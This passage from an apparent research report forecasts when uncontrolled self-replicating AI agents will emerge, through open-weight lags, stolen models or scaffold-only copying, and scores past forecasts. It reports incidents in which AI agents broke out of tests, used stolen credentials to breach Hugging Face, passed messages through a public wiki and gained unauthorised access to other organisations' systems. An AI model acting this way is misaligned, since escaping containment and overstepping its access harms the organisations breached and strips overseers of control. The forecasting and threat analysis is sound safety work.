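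Suppose closed models have reached eight capability levels. Open-weight models matched four of them, after 3, 4, 5 and 8 months. The other four have been unmatched for 6, 6, 9 and 10 months so far. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to handle such data, calculates the share still unmatched at each lag where an open-weight model caught up.

| Months after the closed model | Levels still under observation | Matched at this point | Estimated share still unmatched |
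|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 41.7% |

Two levels drop out after six months because they can't yet be observed for longer. At eight months, one of the remaining three is matched, so the estimated share of levels still unmatched falls by a third, from 62.5% to 41.7%. The median lag is eight months, when this estimate first drops below half. The four completed lags average only five months.

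The method assumes that the unmatched levels are otherwise like the matched ones. This assumption will be wrong if the unmatched levels require a technique that open-weight developers haven't worked out. A single strong model can also match several levels on the same day, so eight levels provide less evidence than eight independent observations would.

For example, in October Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, a score of 160 on its hacking index. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, had scored 162. By 23 October, the lag at that level had therefore lasted six months and had not ended. Epoch AI warns that some of the scores come from only a few tests, so a two-point difference could be noise. But a forecaster who used only the levels that GLM-5.3 had matched would have left this lag out of the estimate.

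The time already spent waiting also changes the forecast. Suppose the lag averages seven months with a standard deviation of three, closed models crossed on 1 June 2026, and no open-weight model had crossed by 1 December. Lags shorter than six months are then ruled out, and the median of the remaining possible lags is about 8.4 months. This puts the crossing in mid-February, rather than on 1 January as the seven-month average alone would suggest.

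### The earliest of several routes

The formula covers only the open-weight route. A stolen closed model or an agent that copies only its scaffold could replicate autonomously first, so the forecast should use the earliest date among the three routes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of success within a year is 30% for the open-weight route, 5% for a stolen model and 10% for scaffold-only replication. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds.

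Depending on how the routes are related, the total could range from 30%, if the less likely routes succeeded only in years when the open-weight route did too, to 45%, if no two routes could succeed in the same year. It is probably somewhat below 40%, because more capable models and weaker defences would help all three routes at once.

The lag affects this total less than it affects the open-weight route alone. In the earlier table, the open-weight route had a 67% chance by 1 December 2027 with a four-month lag and a 23% chance with a 12-month lag. Combining these with the same 5% and 10% for the other routes gives totals of 72% and 34%. If the open-weight route had no chance, the other two would still give a total of 14.5%.

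The first success can also come well before the median date for any single route. If two independent routes each have an even chance of success by December 2027, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds by then. Forecasting each route separately and reporting the earliest median therefore gives a date that is too late.

A simulation handles these relationships better than multiplying probabilities. The forecaster draws a random closed crossing date and uses it for all three routes, so an early crossing makes every route earlier. The open-weight route then gets a random lag and deployment delay, while the others get only their own delays. The program records the earliest of the three dates and repeats the process several thousand times.

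### The lag as warning time

During the lag, defenders know which capabilities open-weight models are likely to gain. AISI calls this period "preparation time" because those with access to the best closed models can act before anyone can download a similar model without safeguards.

Anthropic tried to use the lag by giving trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived. A warning about replication would also give hosting companies time to learn what a self-copying agent looks like on their servers, and give owners of neglected machines time to secure them.

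Defenders' tools would also improve during the lag, but this would help only defenders who can use the best closed models and act on what they find.

The average lag is useful for forecasting the most likely date, but a company that wants its defences ready in time should plan for a shorter one. If the lag is normally distributed with a mean of seven months and a standard deviation of three, there is about a 16% chance that defenders will have less than four months and a 5% chance that they will have about two months or less.

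The warning period starts only when someone notices that closed models can replicate autonomously. If testers need two months to show that a new closed model can do this, a four-month lag leaves two months to prepare for open-weight models that can. METR tried to avoid this delay by looking six months ahead in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its forecast relied on assurances from OpenAI and assumed no sudden breakthrough.

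Finding a weakness early protects users only once the fix reaches them. In the Firefox attacks described in Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), GLM-5.3 started from fixes that were already public, so the defenders' work helped the attacker. Devices that never get updates will be no safer with ten months of warning than with one.

A stolen closed model or an agent that copies only its scaffold would not give this warning. The lag could also disappear for open-weight models if what they lacked turned out to be a better scaffold. Someone could publish one that let both closed and open-weight models replicate, and people would already have the open weights on their own machines.

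## What dates have forecasters given, and what has happened?

Forecasters have predicted that the first model able to replicate, or the first system loose on the internet, would appear between the end of 2025 and 2028. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a case of self-sustaining replication outside a laboratory. Some forecasts were therefore too early, but the main reason doesn't seem to be that forecasters misjudged the open-weight lag.

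### The Rogue Replication Timeline

The most detailed forecast to use the lag is *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) by Alvin Ånestrand, who writes the blog Forecasting AI Futures. It is an alternative version of *AI 2027* that departs from the original in mid-2026. In early 2026, a developer in the scenario builds the first model that can replicate itself and operate without human oversight. The first wave of "rogue AIs", Ånestrand's term for systems that do this, comes about six months later, when a company releases the weights of a model that can also do this.

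Ånestrand separately forecasts when a model could first replicate (capability) and what would set off the first wave (initiation). In the scenario, the trigger is an open-weight release, though Ånestrand also considers other triggers. In a comment on a related post, Ånestrand reasoned that rogue AIs will probably be a few months behind the best closed models because open-weight models are. The scenario's deployment delay, the time between the release and the first wave, is close to zero.

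Some people start the wave by deploying an agent with poor safeguards, and others by deliberately sending one out to replicate, usually with some cryptocurrency to get it started. The number of agents grows exponentially for several months before governments can respond, reaching about 100,000 by November 2026. Eliminating them all would mean shutting down most data centres, so governments target the most harmful agents first.

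About 70% of these agents try to earn money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare, 7% pursue miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive. Many of the agents that earn money send it to the people who launched them, and the cyberwarfare agents start with resources from governments. Ånestrand counts them all as rogue because nobody controls them, even when they still follow instructions. Any agents that a government or criminal still directs wouldn't count as uncontrolled self-running systems.

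If people launched 100 agents on 1 July, the population would have to double about every 12 days to reach the scenario's 100,000 by 1 November. Renting an A100 costs at least $720 a month, so 100,000 agents would need more than $70 million a month unless they shared hardware, stole it or found someone else to pay.

In 2027, the scenario switches from openly released weights to stolen ones. China steals Agent-2, the leading American company's model, in February. A cloud provider then discovers the model running on its servers and sells access to it. Agent-2 soon replaces most of the weaker rogue AIs, and the total rogue population grows to about a million by April and 1.7 million by mid-year. A reader expected larger effects, but Ånestrand argued in reply that Agent-2 is too large for the population to exceed a few million.

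Other scenarios begin with a closed model escaping, so they don't need to allow for a lag. In one, a model called U3 gets onto the internet unnoticed from an insecure cloud server and releases engineered pathogens in 30 cities in June 2026. That date has passed without such an attack. But authors often write scenarios to explore what could happen, so a missed date is weaker evidence against a scenario than against an explicit prediction.

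### What the forecasting sites asked

The forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* in September 2024. In February 2025, the median forecast was 5 November 2026, and the middle half of the forecast ran from December 2025 to October 2027. Only two people had contributed.

Later in 2025, the Metaculus question had three forecasters, and its estimate had moved almost six months earlier, to 13 May 2026. With so few people, one newcomer or one change of mind can move the date that far. The estimate is better treated as the opinion of two or three interested people than as a crowd forecast.

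The question is about capability rather than escape, so a model could qualify even if no one ever released it, and closed and open-weight models count equally. The open-weight lag therefore has no effect on the answer. A forecaster who used the November 2026 median to date an uncontrolled self-running system would still have to add the lag and the deployment delay.

Another question, Metaculus' *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet*, is closer to the event. It resolves as yes if an AI system based on a language model or similar model replicates onto at least 50 devices before 2030. At least ten of the devices must belong to someone other than the main owner, and at least one copy must have replicated in turn. The system can't rely on continued human control, but people may release it deliberately, and a victim may help it by clicking a link.

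These terms don't require the system to last, so an outbreak that the devices' owners cleaned up the next day would count. *AI Warning Signs*, an 18-trader market on the prediction site Manifold, uses the same terms and put the probability at 82% in April 2025. The forecast covers almost five years, so the lack of a confirmed case by December 2026 is only weak evidence that it was too high.

A third question came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who speculated in 2024 that models might be able to "replicate and survive in the wild" between 2025 and 2028. The market *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates* would resolve as yes if Amodei, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta publicly claimed that models had met this condition, so traders were partly betting on what executives would say. One trader wrote that the chance of Amodei making such a claim was the only reason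 not to bet the price down to zero.

### Predictions from 2026

The predictions became more specific in 2026. In an online discussion in August, one person predicted that by the end of the year there would be a self-replicating AI agent on the internet that people couldn't eradicate "despite our best efforts". They expected it to have almost no effect on daily life.

This forecaster expected the first such agent to use stolen access to hosted models instead of running a model on each machine it reached. In this scaffold-only replication, the files that hold the agent's instructions and memories would matter more than the weights. The forecaster argued that some GPU owners outside the United States would sell access for cryptocurrency without asking questions.

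A second participant thought the end of 2026 was a bit early and gave July 2027. They expected a worm that steals computing power wherever it can, including from neglected university GPUs. They doubted that anyone would try their hardest to remove it, because most people would laugh at it as a curiosity and move on.

A third participant put the chance that such an agent already existed at 30%, though it would probably be small. Another pointed out that people try harder to remove agents that cause more trouble. An agent that writes blog posts or runs small cryptocurrency scams might survive because nobody bothers to remove it. That would make it hard to tell whether the first prediction had come true, since an agent's survival doesn't show that it is hard to remove if nobody has tried.

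In a September essay calling for the industry to slow down, Amodei made the more alarming forecast that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. That would be between March and September 2027. Amodei thought a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, could cause billions of dollars in damage.

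Anthropic repeated the warning in October, when it published Zhou and Freeman's experiments on small devices. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quoted the concern that "there's no centralised point to shut off", but it also quoted an expert who saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) found the threat less novel than it seems.

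Anthropic has better access to closed models than almost any outside forecaster, so its warnings deserve some weight. It also sells closed models and competes with companies that give their models away. Neither fact shows whether Amodei's dates are right, and the first date is still three months away.

### What has happened so far

News reports in 2026 often described AI agents as having "gone rogue" or "escaped". These phrases cover several kinds of event, most of which don't involve replication.

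| Kind of event | Examples | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent runs with a host or a human sponsor | The agents on iLands | The platform |
| An agent breaks the rules of a test | The Hugging Face breach; four incidents at Anthropic | The developer running the test |
| People use AI to attack others | Extortion and a suspected state campaign using Claude in 2025 | The attackers; Anthropic, as the model's host |
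| A system copies itself and keeps going without anyone's support | No confirmed case outside laboratories | Nobody could readily do so |

The agent that emailed Toby Ord in July is an example of the first kind. It was one of several hundred on the iLands platform, each with a balance of tokens that it used to keep running. It had 5,163 tokens left and was using about 168 a day, so it would run out in about a month. One participant in the August discussion cited the email as a sign that the prediction was already coming true. But the agent had not copied itself, and it would stop when its tokens ran out or the platform shut down.

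The Hugging Face breach was much more serious. Two OpenAI models got out of a supposedly secure test, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Gizmodo reported that many agents had coordinated and called themselves a "swarm". OpenAI also disclosed a separate incident in which its agents used a public wiki as a message board.

A swarm of agents isn't necessarily a replicating system. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model on its own servers and stop them all by switching the servers off. The breach would have counted as full escape only if the models had started running somewhere OpenAI couldn't reach.

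*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the breach to distinguish four kinds of rogue activity. Breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment have both happened. The other two, full escape and insider infiltration, were still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October, though perhaps not far off. An uncontrolled self-running system would require something like full escape, unless it started from an open-weight model that was never contained.

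Some critics object to the word "rogue." Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents in which agents evaded containment and called the term an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted by Ortutay, said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed extremely lax security.

Misra's point matters more for whether AI systems are developing their own goals than for the forecasts, which don't depend on why a system spreads. A worm that copies itself because someone told it to is just as hard to remove as one that does so on its own initiative. But the breach is weak evidence that replication is close, because the test gave the agents a goal and a company paid for their computing power.

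Anthropic's incidents show that such events can go unnoticed for months. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. It announced them on 30 July, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found some that its search had missed. They revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

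In that case, Anthropic had a full record of what its own model had done and still took about seven months to find the problem. Nobody has such a record for an open-weight model running on a stranger's computer. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore good evidence against a large population of replicating agents, but only weak evidence against a few small populations.

The attacks of 2025 involved people from the start. In August of that year, Anthropic disclosed that criminals had used Claude for large-scale extortion, and that a criminal with only basic coding skills had sold ransomware made with AI. Less than three months later, it announced that it had stopped a campaign probably run by a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". The agents needed little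 help during the attack, but people had chosen the targets, and Anthropic could cut off the attackers' access.

Systems have gone further in the laboratory. In *Import AI 467*, Clark described Guan and colleagues' worm as self-sustaining, but the researchers could end the experiment at any time.

### How the forecasts have done

A forecast of an uncontrolled, self-running AI system can be right about some steps and wrong about others. The table compares the main forecasts with what had happened by early December 2026.

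| Forecast | Capability | Open release | Attempt | Survival | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue Replication Timeline | About right for easy copying; unproven for full replication | About right for easy copying | No confirmed launch | No confirmed case | Failed |
| Metaculus, May or November 2026 | Met for easy copying; unproven for full replication | Not part of the forecast | Not part of the forecast | Not part of the forecast | Not part of the forecast |
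| August prediction, end of 2026 | Unproven | Not necessarily needed | No confirmed launch | No confirmed case, with weeks left | Little effect on daily life, as predicted |
| August prediction, July 2027 | Open | Open | Open | Open | No number given |
| Amodei, March–September 2027 | Open | Not necessarily needed | Open | Open | Open |

Ånestrand's date for capability looks accurate by an easy standard, since Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, usually succeeded in Palisade's test. The date was probably too early for full replication, because even METR's high projection for April 2026 was below the time horizon it thought an agent would need.

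Ånestrand's assumed six-month lag also looks about right for easy copying, or perhaps slightly too long, since open-weight models trailed by roughly three to six months.

No wave of self-replicating agents followed. Some people may have launched agents that failed, since an amateur's failed attempt would leave little trace. But the forecast of 100,000 agents by November was clearly wrong. In the scenario, the agents are common enough that governments set up teams to track them and the public briefly panics, and nothing like that has happened.

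An error in the lag could change this last number a lot, because exponential growth magnifies delays. In the earlier example, which assumes a six-month lag, 100 agents start on 1 July and double about every 12 days. With an eight-month lag, they would start on 1 September and number only about 3,000 by 1 November, smaller by a factor of 30. With a ten-month lag, the first 100 would be just starting on 1 November.

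A longer lag would be a good explanation if closed models had become capable of full replication in early 2026 and open-weight models still weren't. But there is little evidence that closed models had become capable by then. Ånestrand more likely predicted full capability too early, or allowed too little time between a capable open release and an attempt that lasts. The laboratory tests can't distinguish between these errors, because they didn't measure survival.

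The Metaculus forecasters have a better record, mainly because they predicted less. Both their 2026 dates fit the laboratory results if easy copying counts as self-replication. Palisade published its chain of copies on 7 May, six days before the later estimate. If self-replication also requires getting resources and persisting, no public result has met the standard, and the earlier forecast's upper quartile of October 2027 has not passed.

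The August prediction for the end of 2026 has a few weeks left. If it fails, the open-weight lag probably won't be the cause, because its author expected the agent to use models that other people host. It's more likely that hosts will have cut such agents off, or that agents still can't keep getting the accounts and money they need. The claim that small ones already exist can't be scored until someone finds one or has a reliable way to look for them.

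The lag matters most for the July 2027 prediction, since a worm on neglected machines needs a model small enough to run on them. If the lag of six to 12 months for gaming cards applies to replication, such a worm would be possible by July 2027 only if closed models could replicate by some point between July 2026 and January 2027. With a lag of two years, as Osman's forecast for GLM-5.2 implies, closed models would have needed that ability by July 2025, when Claude Opus 4 rarely managed even easy copying.
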